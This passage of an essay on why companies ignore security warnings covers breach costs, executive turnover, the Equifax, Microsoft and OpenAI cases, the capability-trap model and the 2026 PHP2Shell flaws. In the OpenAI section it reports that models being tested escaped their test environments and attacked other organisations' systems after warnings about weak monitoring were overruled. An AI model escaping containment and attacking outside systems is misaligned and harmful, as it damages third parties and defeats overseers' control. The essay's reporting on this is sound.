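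Customers may suffer more from hidden breaches, since they don't know to replace a card or change a password. Published figures could therefore overstate the cost to companies and understate the cost to everyone else. Both errors would make companies' incentives look better than they are. The first error should be smaller in insurance data, because a company may tell its insurer about a breach that it keeps from the public.

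Managers who own shares normally lose money when bad news comes out, but they can sell first. Amir and colleagues (2019) found significant insider trading before the public learned of attacks that companies had withheld. Managers were less likely to trade this way when state law clearly required them to report an attack.

### Who loses pay or a job

Some executives did lose their jobs after famous breaches. The chief executive of the American retailer Target stepped down soon after its 2013 breach, according to Fortune (2015), though some observers gave other reasons for his departure. CIO Africa's *7 security incidents that cost CISOs their jobs* reports that Equifax's security chief and its chief information officer (CIO), who ran its computer systems, left within weeks of its breach. Equifax's chief executive also retired. But a breach is less newsworthy when nobody loses a job, so a list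 of dismissals can't show how often breaches lead to them.

*The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (2019) found that CIOs were more likely to leave after breaches caused by deficient systems, but not after those caused by fraud or human error. Chief executives were more likely to leave after breaches caused by deficient systems or human error. Chief financial officers were no more likely to leave after any kind of breach.

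This complicates the simplest version of the incentive argument, because executives do seem to be penalized for deficient systems, the sort of problem that engineers can warn about. A London School of Economics blog post by the same researchers suggests that boards may dismiss executives to distance themselves from the breach. The dismissal may be only symbolic if the company leaves the weakness in place. Even so, the prospect of dismissal gives a CIO a reason to act before a breach.

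Other studies found less effect on executives' jobs. The study of 41 breached companies found that they were no more likely to fire their chief executive after a breach, according to CIO's *Firms pay CEOs more, shareholders less in wake of data breach*. A 2018 draft by Kamiya and colleagues cites one study that found no significant change in executive departures and another that found directors more likely to leave.

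The survey reported in Security Magazine's *One third of organizations changed leadership after a cyberattack* is weaker counterevidence than it seems. Nearly all of the 1,600 security and IT leaders questioned had experienced an attack in the previous year, with an average of 47 each. When attacks are that common, almost any change of leadership comes after one, whether or not the attack caused it.

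Chief executives who stay don't seem to lose much pay. Kamiya and colleagues found no significant change in their total pay after attacks that exposed financial information. Bonuses fell by five percentage points as a share of total pay, and boards replaced some stock options with restricted shares, which reward risk-taking less. The study of 41 companies found that chief executives' pay rose in the five years after a breach, while pay at companies without one fell. With so few companies, a few very large pay packages could produce that result.

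Executives can also leave before anything happens. In January 2024, the median American employee had been with their employer for 3.9 years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cyentia puts a typical company's chance of a significant incident at 9.3% a year. If a manager refuses a repair and changes jobs two years later, the chance that no incident has happened by then is

$$(1 - 0.093)^2 \approx 0.82.$$

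A manager who stays for four years still has a 68% chance of leaving before the first incident. The chance of leaving before a breach through the server the engineer reported is even higher, because the 9.3% annual risk covers every route into the company. These figures assume an average risk, and a manager at a company with many neglected servers should expect worse odds.

Researchers know much less about what happens to engineers. Listed companies publish the names and pay of their top executives, so researchers can follow them after a breach. No similar record shows whether an engineer who ignored a flaw lost a promotion, or whether one who reported it kept her job. The 0.05 chance of blame in the engineer's private calculation is therefore a guess.

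### For whom a breach is cheap

The insurer Chubb's claims for 2025 give a rough estimate of what breaches cost in an average year. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that small companies made about one claim for every 100 policies, at an average cost of $142,000, so the expected cost is about $1,400 per company each year. Medium-sized companies made just over five claims per 100 policies, at about $759,000 each, or roughly $38,000 per company each year. Even the larger amount is less than the cost of employing one engineer, and far less than the $1m cost of the booking company's programme.

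These figures exclude uninsured losses, which could close a small company. But for most small and medium-sized companies, breaches are cheap enough on average to make neglecting security financially tempting. An insured company pays only part of the loss, although a claim may raise its premiums.

Very large companies have more to lose. Chubb's large customers made about ten claims per 100 policies in 2025. If one in ten companies of the size that Kamiya and colleagues studied suffered an attack each year that lowered its value by $495m, the expected loss to shareholders would be nearly $50m a year per company. The true figure is probably lower, because not every claim involves such an attack, but even a fifth of that amount would pay for a lot of patching. If such a company leaves a dangerous server unrepaired, it is therefore hard to argue that the repair wasn't worth the cost to shareholders.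 Its managers' own incentives, or their failure to understand the warning, become more likely explanations.

Among those managers, the CIO has the clearest personal reason to prevent a breach caused by deficient systems. Chief executives also face some risk of losing their jobs, though the evidence is mixed and their total pay seems fairly safe. A department head who refuses to delay the summer booking page probably has the least to fear. He can move to another company before attackers find the server, and few people outside his old company would connect him with the breach.

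## Case records: Equifax, Microsoft and OpenAI

Outsiders seldom learn what a manager knew when he refused to fix a problem. But after a few very large failures, congressional investigators and reporters obtained internal messages or interviewed the people involved. They can sometimes say who raised a problem, who refused to fix it and what reason they gave, details that share prices and most surveys can't show.

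### Equifax: the order that missed the server

Equifax is one of the three large American credit bureaus, which collect people's financial histories and sell them to lenders. In 2017 attackers stole its personal data on 148 million people, nearly half the US population, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free software package for building web applications. The flaw was public and a patch already existed.

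Most of the dates below come from *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The date of the internal patch order comes from a blog post, Surfing Complexity's *The Equifax breach report* (2018).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | The US government's computer emergency team publishes a warning about the Struts flaw |
| 9 March | Equifax's vulnerability team tells staff to patch within 48 hours |
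| 10 March | Intruders find the flaw on Equifax's online dispute portal and confirm that they can run commands there |
| About 15 March | Equifax scans its network for the flaw and misses the portal |
| 13 May | Attackers begin the theft |
| 29 July | Staff replace an expired certificate and notice the attack |
| 30 July | Equifax takes the portal offline |
| 7 September | Equifax tells the public |

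Equifax's 48-hour deadline for patching expired on 11 March, a day after the first intruders had tested the portal, so meeting it might not have kept them out. But those intruders took no data, and Equifax officials described the theft in May as a separate incident. After the deadline, the company still had 63 days to install the patch, which would probably have prevented that theft.

Equifax officials told GAO that the mailing list for the order was out of date, so the people responsible for patching the portal never received it. A Senate subcommittee gave a different account in 2019. The developer who knew that Equifax used Struts in the portal was not on the list of about 400 people, but his manager was and didn't pass the message on.

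The scan should have caught the mistake, but it missed the portal because of the directory it ran in, according to Surfing Complexity. *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach* (2018), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that Equifax used two commercial scanning tools and both failed. The hotel-booking company's scanner missed the loyalty server for a similar reason. Scanning the wrong place is arguably worse than not scanning at all, because the clean result reassures people.

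Equifax also had a device for spotting suspicious traffic leaving its network. The device could inspect encrypted traffic only if it had a valid digital certificate, a file that systems use to prove their identity. The certificate had expired, so the attackers could send data out for about 76 days without setting off an alarm. An administrator who replaced the certificate recognised signs of an intrusion.

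Investigators disagree about how long the certificate had been out of date. GAO says it expired about ten months before the breach. The House committee says the device went without a valid certificate for 19 months, and the Senate subcommittee says eight. By all three accounts, the device was unable to inspect encrypted traffic before the theft began. The House committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 used to monitor important parts of its business.

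### Who was supposed to patch it

Equifax knew about its patching problem long before March 2017. According to the Senate subcommittee, its internal auditors found more than 8,500 known, unrepaired vulnerabilities in 2015, including more than 1,000 on systems accessible from outside the company. The auditors described the company's way of checking patches as an "honor system" and noted that it had no complete inventory of its computers and software. Equifax didn't repeat the audit before the breach.

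With an inventory, the vulnerability team would have known which servers ran Struts and who maintained them. According to Crowell & Moring, staff asked several times for money to build one, and the company refused. Equifax instead relied on employees to name themselves the owners of particular systems. An employee who volunteered would get more work and more of the blame, so it isn't surprising that some systems had no clear owner.

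Responsibility was not much better organized among Equifax's senior managers. The chief security officer, whose staff wrote the security rules, reported to the head of the legal department. The chief information officer, whose staff had to carry out those rules, reported to the chief executive. The chief security officer therefore had no direct authority over the people who installed patches. The chief information officer told Senate investigators that patching was the job of people six levels below him.

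The March order failed at the second of the four steps a warning has to pass. Someone noticed the flaw within a day and ordered a repair, but the order didn't reach anyone who knew the portal needed it. Neither the mum effect nor the deaf effect describes this very well, because nobody seems to have hidden the flaw, and nobody with authority over the portal considered the patch and refused it.

The requests for an inventory failed at the fourth step, when the people who controlled money refused them. That refusal is a clearer example of the deaf effect than anything that happened in March. It also made the later failure more likely, because without an inventory the vulnerability team had to send its order to 400 people and hope the right ones were among them.

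Equifax dismissed a senior vice-president, Graeme Payne, in October 2017 for not forwarding the order. The day after the dismissal, Richard Smith, who had just retired as chief executive, told Congress that an individual had failed to pass on the order. Payne told House investigators that nobody could expect a person in his job to forward every alert to staff three or four levels below.

If one of 400 recipients is blamed at random after a breach, each faces a 0.25% chance of blame, which gives them very little reason to act differently. For the booking company's engineer, that chance had to exceed about 15% before speaking up became the better choice personally.

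### What Equifax said in its defence

The Senate subcommittee concluded that Equifax had neglected security for years and had a culture of complacency, according to The Hill's *Senate panel accuses Equifax of neglecting cybersecurity ahead of 2017 breach*. Mark Begor, who became chief executive after the breach, apologised for it but disputed the findings. He argued that a breach did not prove that a company had no security programme or did not take security seriously.

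Begor is right about that, but the case against Equifax also rests on the criticism its auditors wrote two years before the breach. The company could have acted on that criticism without predicting which flaw attackers would use.

The official accounts also have weaknesses. GAO relied on Equifax's documents and officials and did not independently check the company's security. Republican staff wrote the main House report, using 122,000 pages of documents and transcribed interviews with three former employees, while Democratic staff published a shorter one that focused on new laws. The basic sequence of events is probably right, because investigators from both chambers and GAO broadly agree on it. It is much less clear why managers refused to pay for an inventory, and the public accounts don't say how much money staff requested. Without that figure, nobody can say whether the refusal was a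 bad decision at the time.

### Microsoft: a weakness that everyone agreed about

At Microsoft, an engineer did reach the people who could act. In the ProPublica investigation *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw*, Dudley and Burke (2024) tell the story mostly through Andrew Harris, whom Microsoft had hired to keep intruders out of sensitive networks.

In 2016 Harris was investigating a break-in at a large American technology company. The attackers had reached the company's data in the cloud and left little trace. After months of research, Harris found a weakness in a Microsoft product that millions of people used at work to sign in to cloud programs. An attacker who had already broken into an organisation's own network could use the weakness to pose as an employee and read that person's files without setting off an alarm.

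Harris told colleagues about the weakness, including the security team that decides which reported flaws Microsoft should fix. The team objected that an attacker would first need control of a computer inside the customer's network, so the weakness didn't meet its criteria. He also went to the managers responsible for the product, who he recalled "violently agreed" that the problem was huge and "violently disagreed" that Microsoft should fix it quickly. They preferred working on a long-term replacement.

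Harris had a temporary fix, which was for customers to switch off a popular feature that let employees sign in once to open nearly all their work programs. That would have been inconvenient, and Microsoft would have had to tell customers why it was necessary. According to Harris, a product leader said that acknowledging the weakness could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning government cloud business. The US government was about to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing.

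Harris warned some customers himself and helped the New York Police Department apply his fix. He left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, American officials learned that Russian hackers had broken into government agencies and companies through SolarWinds' network software. The hackers also used the sign-in weakness, and their victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US stockpile of nuclear weapons.

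### Was it a vulnerability?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product or service. When ProPublica sent questions in 2024, the company declined to make Smith available for an interview. It said it took all security issues seriously and that its assessment of this one had gone through several reviews and matched "the industry consensus".

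Some evidence supports that last claim. In November 2017 researchers at CyberArk, another security company, publicly described a way to abuse this kind of sign-in system. They wrote that it was not a vulnerability in Microsoft's product, because an attacker first needed extensive control of the victim's network. Researchers at the security firm Mandiant demonstrated related attacks in 2019. Outside experts were warning customers about the danger, even though at least some of them agreed with Microsoft that it was not a vulnerability.

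But the name matters less than whether customers could have protected themselves. An attacker who must first break into a network still benefits from a weakness inside it. The usual reason for withholding a warning, that it would also inform attackers, became much weaker after CyberArk published its research. Microsoft could then have repeated public information and told its most exposed customers how to reduce the risk.

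The security team's decision resembles a failure Gogoll describes, in which managers turn a broad concern into a narrow technical question. Harris was asking whether Microsoft's customers were in danger, but the team considered whether the weakness met its definition of a vulnerability and decided that it didn't. Even if the team applied its definition correctly, the customers could still be in danger.

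Harris's warning failed at the fourth step, at least with the product managers. If he remembers the meeting accurately, they believed him but gave the work a low priority. More evidence of the danger would probably not have changed much.

### When the warning itself costs money

The booking company's engineer asks for a repair that costs $1m a year. Harris's temporary remedy would have required little new code, but the announcement could have been expensive for Microsoft. Suppose it lowered the company's chance of winning $10bn of business by two percentage points. The expected loss would be

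$$0.02 \times \$10\text{bn} = \$200\text{m}$$

in revenue. Microsoft would lose this money as soon as the customer chose a rival, whether or not an attack ever happened. If it said nothing and attackers did use the weakness, much of the damage would fall on customers.

These numbers are invented, and lost revenue isn't the same as lost profit. The example also leaves out the business Microsoft might lose if customers later found out it had kept quiet, which could be worth far more than $200m. But the product leader would lose the contract during the current sales campaign, and someone else might be running the product by the time of the second loss.

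The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence that Harris gave a warning. It comes mainly from his memory of conversations, and he later joined CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft. Microsoft didn't dispute Dudley and Burke's findings, according to their article, but a company may choose not to dispute a story for legal reasons or to avoid prolonging it. Internal emails about the government contracts would be much better evidence of why the managers waited.

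It is also unclear how much damage an earlier warning would have prevented. Harris's remedy would not have stopped the hackers from first getting into many victims' systems through SolarWinds, though it might have stopped them from moving into some victims' cloud accounts. Some customers would have ignored the advice because they liked having to sign in only once, so even an immediate announcement would have protected only some of those at risk.

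### OpenAI before and after ChatGPT

The record on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is less clear-cut because employees raised different security problems over several years and the company disputes parts of the story.

The earliest warnings came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that staff had taken concerns to top leaders and the board. The staff argued that security was weak enough for foreign governments and other outsiders to learn the company's technical secrets. Some left those conversations believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

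The employees' belief doesn't establish what management decided. Leaders might have thought the danger exaggerated, or started repairs that the employees never saw. The warnings failed at the fourth step if the employees were right that leaders heard them and put competition first, or at the third if leaders didn't believe them. Reuters' sources gave their accounts years later, after some of the feared lapses had become public.

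In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system where OpenAI employees discussed the design of their technology. The journalist Cade Metz revealed this in July 2024. His sources said the hacker hadn't reached the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

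Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on making advanced AI safe, sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he said the memo was a large part of the reason. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure, and accused him of leaking information. He replied that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback after removing what he considered sensitive.

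OpenAI also rejected his description of the intrusion and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined. That doesn't address the broader claim in his memo, since a company can repair one weakness and leave others. His dismissal also doesn't show that the board ignored him. To judge that, one would need to know what security work OpenAI approved or refused after receiving the memo.

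### Leaving quietly

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or even mention the agreement itself. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned in the company's future profits, and for some, those shares were worth more than everything else they owned.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the restrictions and removed them from its exit papers.

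An agreement can discourage employees from speaking even if the company never enforces it, because they know how much they could lose but not how the company will behave. If an employee has $2m in equity and sees a 5% chance of losing it, the expected loss from speaking is $100,000. The agreements could therefore have kept people quiet even if, as Altman said, nobody had lost anything.

Such agreements also distort case records. Investigators and reporters often depend on former employees, who no longer have a job to protect. A company that can keep them quiet will appear to have had fewer warnings than one that lets them speak.

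OpenAI later published its rules for employees who report problems. According to OpenAI (2026), the rules prohibit retaliation and allow employees to report to government agencies. Employees have also had a 24-hour anonymous reporting line since April 2024. Some reports may go to the board's audit committee. But current and former employees still can't reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

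The exception for trade secrets is reasonable, because a detailed public account of a weakness could help an attacker. It can also lead to disputes, because an engineer may be unable to explain why a system is dangerous without describing how it works, and the company can then treat the conversation as either a protected concern or a leak.

### The tests that had to finish on time

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, September 2026) describes a more direct refusal, based on messages the newspaper's reporters had seen. Two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while it tested what they could do. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time.

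Some months later, OpenAI models got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The warning had failed at the fourth step. It had reached people with authority, who gave a deadline as their reason for not slowing down. The booking company's manager has a similar reason for leaving the loyalty server unpatched.

These emails are stronger evidence than the recollections about the years before ChatGPT, because the employees wrote them before the models got out. They don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks, since it might only have let OpenAI notice sooner, as a valid certificate would have at Equifax. It would also help to know how long the extra monitoring would have delayed the release, because the executives' decision would look much worse if the delay were two days than if it were six months.

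The Straits Times reprinted the article with an automatically generated summary. According to the summary, OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. The summary also mentions independent researchers who had found several security flaws at OpenAI and whose reports the company at first dismissed. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI had trouble heeding warnings from outsiders as well as from its own staff.

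### Three dismissals in October

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke company rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings had anything to do with their safety concerns or their willingness to speak out.

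The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, even though talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages to METR and the rules that applied to them. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he shouldn't have. A company can also find a real breach of its rules and punish it more severely because it finds the employee troublesome. It would help to know how OpenAI had treated employees who broke the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety.

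The remaining staff have to decide what to do before anyone settles the facts. In the calculation for the booking company's engineer, the expected loss is 4.6 units if she warns and 1.5 if she stays silent, with the loss of her job and good name counted as 100. If a dismissal elsewhere in the company persuades her that warning adds 5 percentage points to her chance of losing both, the expected loss from warning rises to 9.6. Warning would then be the better choice only if her chance of being blamed for silence were above about 32%, up from 15%. The dismissal would have this effect even if it was entirely justified, provided she didn't know it was.

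In October OpenAI also disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Several former employees told Reuters that they weren't surprised. This is weak evidence that they had predicted anything, because people who think a company is careless are rarely surprised by bad news about it. Two people said that OpenAI had begun to change its strategy to deal with security problems. If that is right, either the earlier warnings eventually had some effect or the public incidents prompted the change after the warnings had failed to.

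### Why investigators usually find a warning

The congressional report on Equifax's mailing list, Harris's story and the emails at OpenAI all became news after something had gone wrong. Nobody would have written the Equifax report if the attackers had chosen another company. We can't tell from these cases how often ignoring a warning leads to disaster, because they don't include the ignored warnings that led to nothing, though they can show that a warning failed and sometimes how.

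Known flaws are so common that investigators will find them at almost any company. Veracode's figure was that 82% of organisations had flaws open for more than a year. Suppose that the share is 82% among companies that avoid a breach in a given year and 95% among those that have one. If a typical company has a 9.3% chance of a significant incident in a year, learning that it has old flaws raises the chance to only

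$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.093}{0.95 \times 0.093 + 0.82 \times 0.907} \approx 10.6\%.$$

"They knew and did nothing" would be true of nearly every breached company in this example and most of the others. The number of flaws and the systems they affect would be much more informative. In Equifax's case, the 1,000 or so old flaws that outsiders could reach in 2015 are more damning than an email about Struts.

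Knowing the outcome also changes how important a warning looks. The vulnerability team's message of 9 March was one of many alerts, and Payne complained that nobody could have treated them all as urgent. After the breach, readers see only that message and know that the flaw it described mattered. The House committee called the breach "entirely preventable", which may be true, but Equifax's managers had to choose among thousands of flaws without knowing which one attackers would exploit.

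Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) measured its effect on judgements of negligence. They asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said it should. A second group read similar information but also learned that the city hadn't paid and that a flood had followed. In that group, 57% judged the city negligent, though the researchers had asked both groups to apply the same standard. Someone reading about Equifax today, like the second group, already knows the outcome.

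Case records may also make the deaf effect look more common than it is. Harris told colleagues about his concerns and the OpenAI employees sent emails, so reporters had evidence to find. An engineer who noticed a weakness and said nothing leaves no such evidence, and has good reason not to tell an investigator later. Even if half of all predictable failures began with this kind of silence, a collection of famous cases might include almost none of them.

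The people who supply the records have interests too. A former employee may want to defend their reputation, win a lawsuit or help a new employer, and a company may want to limit its legal liability or keep its customers. Equifax, for example, had an obvious reason to describe a long-standing problem as one person's mistake. Lawsuits uncover more documents, as in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds and the WhatsApp security chief's case against Meta, but each side chooses the documents that help it.

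### A fairer comparison

A better study would start with warnings instead of disasters. Researchers could take every serious security warning that staff at a group of companies recorded in one year, including false alarms and warnings that managers acted on. They would then follow all the companies for several years. With 1,000 warnings, the result might look like this:

| | Breach through the reported flaw | No such breach |
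|---|---|---|
| **Managers acted** | 2 | 198 |
| **Managers refused or delayed** | 16 | 784 |

Reporters would probably hear about some of the 16 refused warnings that ended in a breach and none of the 784 that didn't. In this invented example, refusing a warning doubled the chance of a breach, from 1% to 2%. If four of the 200 warnings that managers acted on had also ended in a breach, the rate would have been 2% in both groups, but the 16 breaches would look the same to reporters.

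Even the full table could be misleading, because managers tend to repair the flaws that look most dangerous. The researchers would need to compare warnings of similar severity about similarly exposed systems. They should also ask experts who don't know the outcome to judge each decision, using only what the manager knew that day, the cost of the repair and the other pending warnings. They could find flaws that nobody warned about by comparing the companies' scan results with their tickets and by interviewing engineers before any breach occurred.

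The Senate subcommittee compared Equifax with its two main competitors, TransUnion and Experian, which had access to the same public information about Struts in March 2017. TransUnion began patching within days. Experian hired a security firm to look for the flaw, and when the firm found it on a server, Experian took the server offline and began patching it. Both companies kept inventories of their systems, and neither suffered a breach like Equifax's.

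Three companies are too few to show that the inventories explain the different outcomes, and the subcommittee chose them because one had failed. But thousands of organisations used Struts at the time, and all of them could have seen the same warning on the same day. A study of how quickly each one found and patched its servers would show whether Equifax was unusually careless or unlucky.

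## Repair after the event and compliance in place of prevention

Equifax's auditors found more than 8,500 unrepaired flaws two years before its breach. A backlog like that can build up even if nobody decides to neglect security. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how this happens, using a model called the capability trap.

In the model, a team's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it produces per hour. Capability declines without maintenance because machines wear out and procedures go out of date. In a software team, maintenance includes testing code before release, replacing old components and keeping the list of servers complete.

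Suppose managers want more output than the team delivers, so they press people to work harder. Staff first cut their breaks and stay late. When they run out of spare hours, they take time from maintenance. Output rises at once, but capability takes weeks or months to fall, so the shortcut seems harmless. When capability does fall, output drops below the target again and managers press harder still.

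By contrast, when engineers spend more time on maintenance, output drops first and recovers later, so a manager who gives up after two months sees only the drop.

Managers also tend to mistake the gains from skipped training and maintenance for greater effort. Repenning and Sterman imagine a team under pressure to find six more productive hours per person each week. Staff gain two hours by shortening breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that staff had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure on effort by a factor of three. When the skipped work lowers output months later, he concludes that they are slacking again.

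Staff help to keep the manager misinformed. In every organisation that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely hid serious design problems because they feared retribution from managers. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". At another, their motto was "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution", which gives some support to the idea from the 2016 role-play that people who feel responsible for a problem try to fix it before they report it. The mum effect can therefore be a result of the trap as well as a cause of neglected repairs.

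Promotions make the trap harder to escape. Companies reward people who rescue a failing project at the last minute, while an engineer who prevented a crisis has no visible result to show. One project leader admitted to having been promoted for such rescues. People promoted this way then tend to promote others like themselves.

### A team of ten

The following numbers are invented. The hotel-booking company has ten engineers and a backlog of 200 flaws. Six engineers fix ten flaws each a month, and the other four work on prevention. Each month 60 new flaws arrive, so the backlog stays steady. The company then halves prevention time by moving two engineers to repairs, so the team fixes 80 flaws a month. The earlier prevention work keeps new flaws at 60 for one more month. After that, the monthly number of new flaws rises by five each month until it reaches 100.

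| Month | New flaws | Repaired | Backlog at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 180 |
| 2 | 65 | 80 | 165 |
| 4 | 75 | 80 | 150 |
| 6 | 85 | 80 | 155 |
| 9 | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 80 | 260 |

The backlog shrinks for four months, and a manager who leaves for a better job in month five can truthfully claim to have cut it by a quarter. His successor has 260 open flaws at the end of the year, and the backlog is growing by 20 a month. If she moves the last two engineers from prevention to repairs, the growth stops immediately but starts again when the flaws they would have prevented begin to appear.

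Suppose she moves two engineers back to prevention. Repairs drop immediately to 60 a month, but new flaws fall as slowly as they rose, so the backlog reaches 440 before it levels off. For eight months it is larger than it would have been if she had done nothing, and it is smaller only in the tenth.

The result depends on the assumption that an engineer on prevention eventually keeps out 20 flaws a month, while one on repairs removes ten. If an engineer on prevention kept out only five, moving the two engineers to repairs would have been the right decision. The backlog would be the same for the first three months in either case, so a manager can't tell from early results whether the company has entered the trap.

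### The companies behind the model

Repenning and Sterman based the model on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) gives the fullest account of one of them, an electronics division of an American carmaker, and draws on 64 interviews with 56 people. One executive had led two improvement programmes there. The first cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one and freed enough factory space for the division to cancel two planned plants.

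The second programme was meant to speed up product design and missed most of its objectives. Engineers said they had no time to learn the new tools on top of their normal work, while managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline. The same executive ran both programmes, so leadership can't easily explain the difference in results. But the researchers deliberately picked one dramatic success and one failure and built their theory to fit them, so they can't also serve as a test of it.

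The chemical company Du Pont is a better comparison. It spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment ran 10–15% less of the time. Mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent new ones. A team at the company turned the model into a role-playing game that let staff experience years of deferred maintenance in a few hours. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The keenest managers may have adopted it first, so the programme probably explains only part of the difference.

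BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. One team stopped the refinery from burning off butane. The job took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5m a year. The team's members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years. The case is very similar to the engineer's forgotten server, except that the refinery's owner would have kept the whole saving from an earlier repair, so an externality can't explain the delay.

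*The Capability Trap*, a conference paper that extends the theory to public transport, foster care and hospitals, notes that most evidence for it comes from manufacturing and petrochemicals. Its application to other fields, including security, is a hypothesis.

### Does security debt behave like this?

Recent figures are consistent with the model, but also with simpler explanations. Security debt is more common than it was a year ago, and organisations are fully fixing a smaller share of the flaws that attackers are known to have used.

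Most of that debt doesn't need a trap to explain it. By Veracode's figures, the median organisation can repair about a tenth of its flaws in a month. If it picks them at random, the share still open after a year is

$$0.9^{12} \approx 0.28,$$

and half are still open after about 200 days, not far from the 243 days that Veracode measured. A company working at the ordinary pace will therefore have plenty of year-old flaws even if it has never cut prevention.

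The worsening from one year to the next could come from the trap or from better tools that report more flaws. Timing would help to separate the two. If companies are in the trap, their backlogs should shrink for some months after they cut prevention and then grow, whereas better tools would make backlogs grow at once. To check this, researchers would need both the scan results and records of how security teams spent their hours.

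### PHP: two years, then ten weeks

AI tools that find flaws make the backlog longer, but they also make it riskier to leave old flaws unfixed, as the maintainers of PHP discovered. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

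*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had already pointed to one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair. The options risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash them, or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of the code were busy. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

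The warning in this account failed at the fourth step, where a repair needs time and money, and not because anyone kept quiet or feared a boss. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports PHP, asked companies that run on the language to pay for its security. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the project has one full-time staff member. A repair to PHP has a very large externality, because every website owner benefits from it and each can wait for somebody else to pay.

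The PHP security team was short of time before the news broke. A week earlier, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) described a small group of volunteers and contractors who read every report and tried to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) notes that reports were rising while the number of contributors stayed about the same.

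In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over machines running PHP. Pearlman (2026) says in *PHP2Shell* that the fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Developers and their partners finished it in about ten weeks, after failing to settle on a repair in the previous two years. The work was evidently possible, but enough of the right people made time for it only in an emergency.

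This makes it riskier to defer a repair because a flaw is "too hard to exploit." Pearlman calls it the end of that reason for deferral, which goes too far, because no team can fix everything at once. Suppose a team sets aside 100 flaws that nobody knows how to exploit, and each has a 1% chance a year that somebody will find a way. After two years, the team should expect two to have become exploitable. If AI raises the chance to 10% a year, it should expect 19. The team could still be right to leave the other 81 alone, but it would have to review its deferred flaws much more often than most teams do.

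AI tools can also report more flaws than a team can repair. If a new scanner doubled the flaws reported to the booking company from 60 to 120 a month, and the original six engineers still repaired 60, the backlog would grow from 200 to 920 in a year. Most of those flaws would already have been in the code, so the company would be less safe only if attackers had a similar scanner, which they probably would. AI can help write repairs too, but that would have only partly helped PHP's developers, whose main difficulty was deciding which users' software to risk breaking.

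Few companies were ready when the patches were released. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the attackers' first attempts to 17 October, four days earlier. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that security agencies told operators to patch immediately or take their systems offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to check that it had worked. Equifax had the same trouble with Struts nine years earlier because it had no complete inventory.

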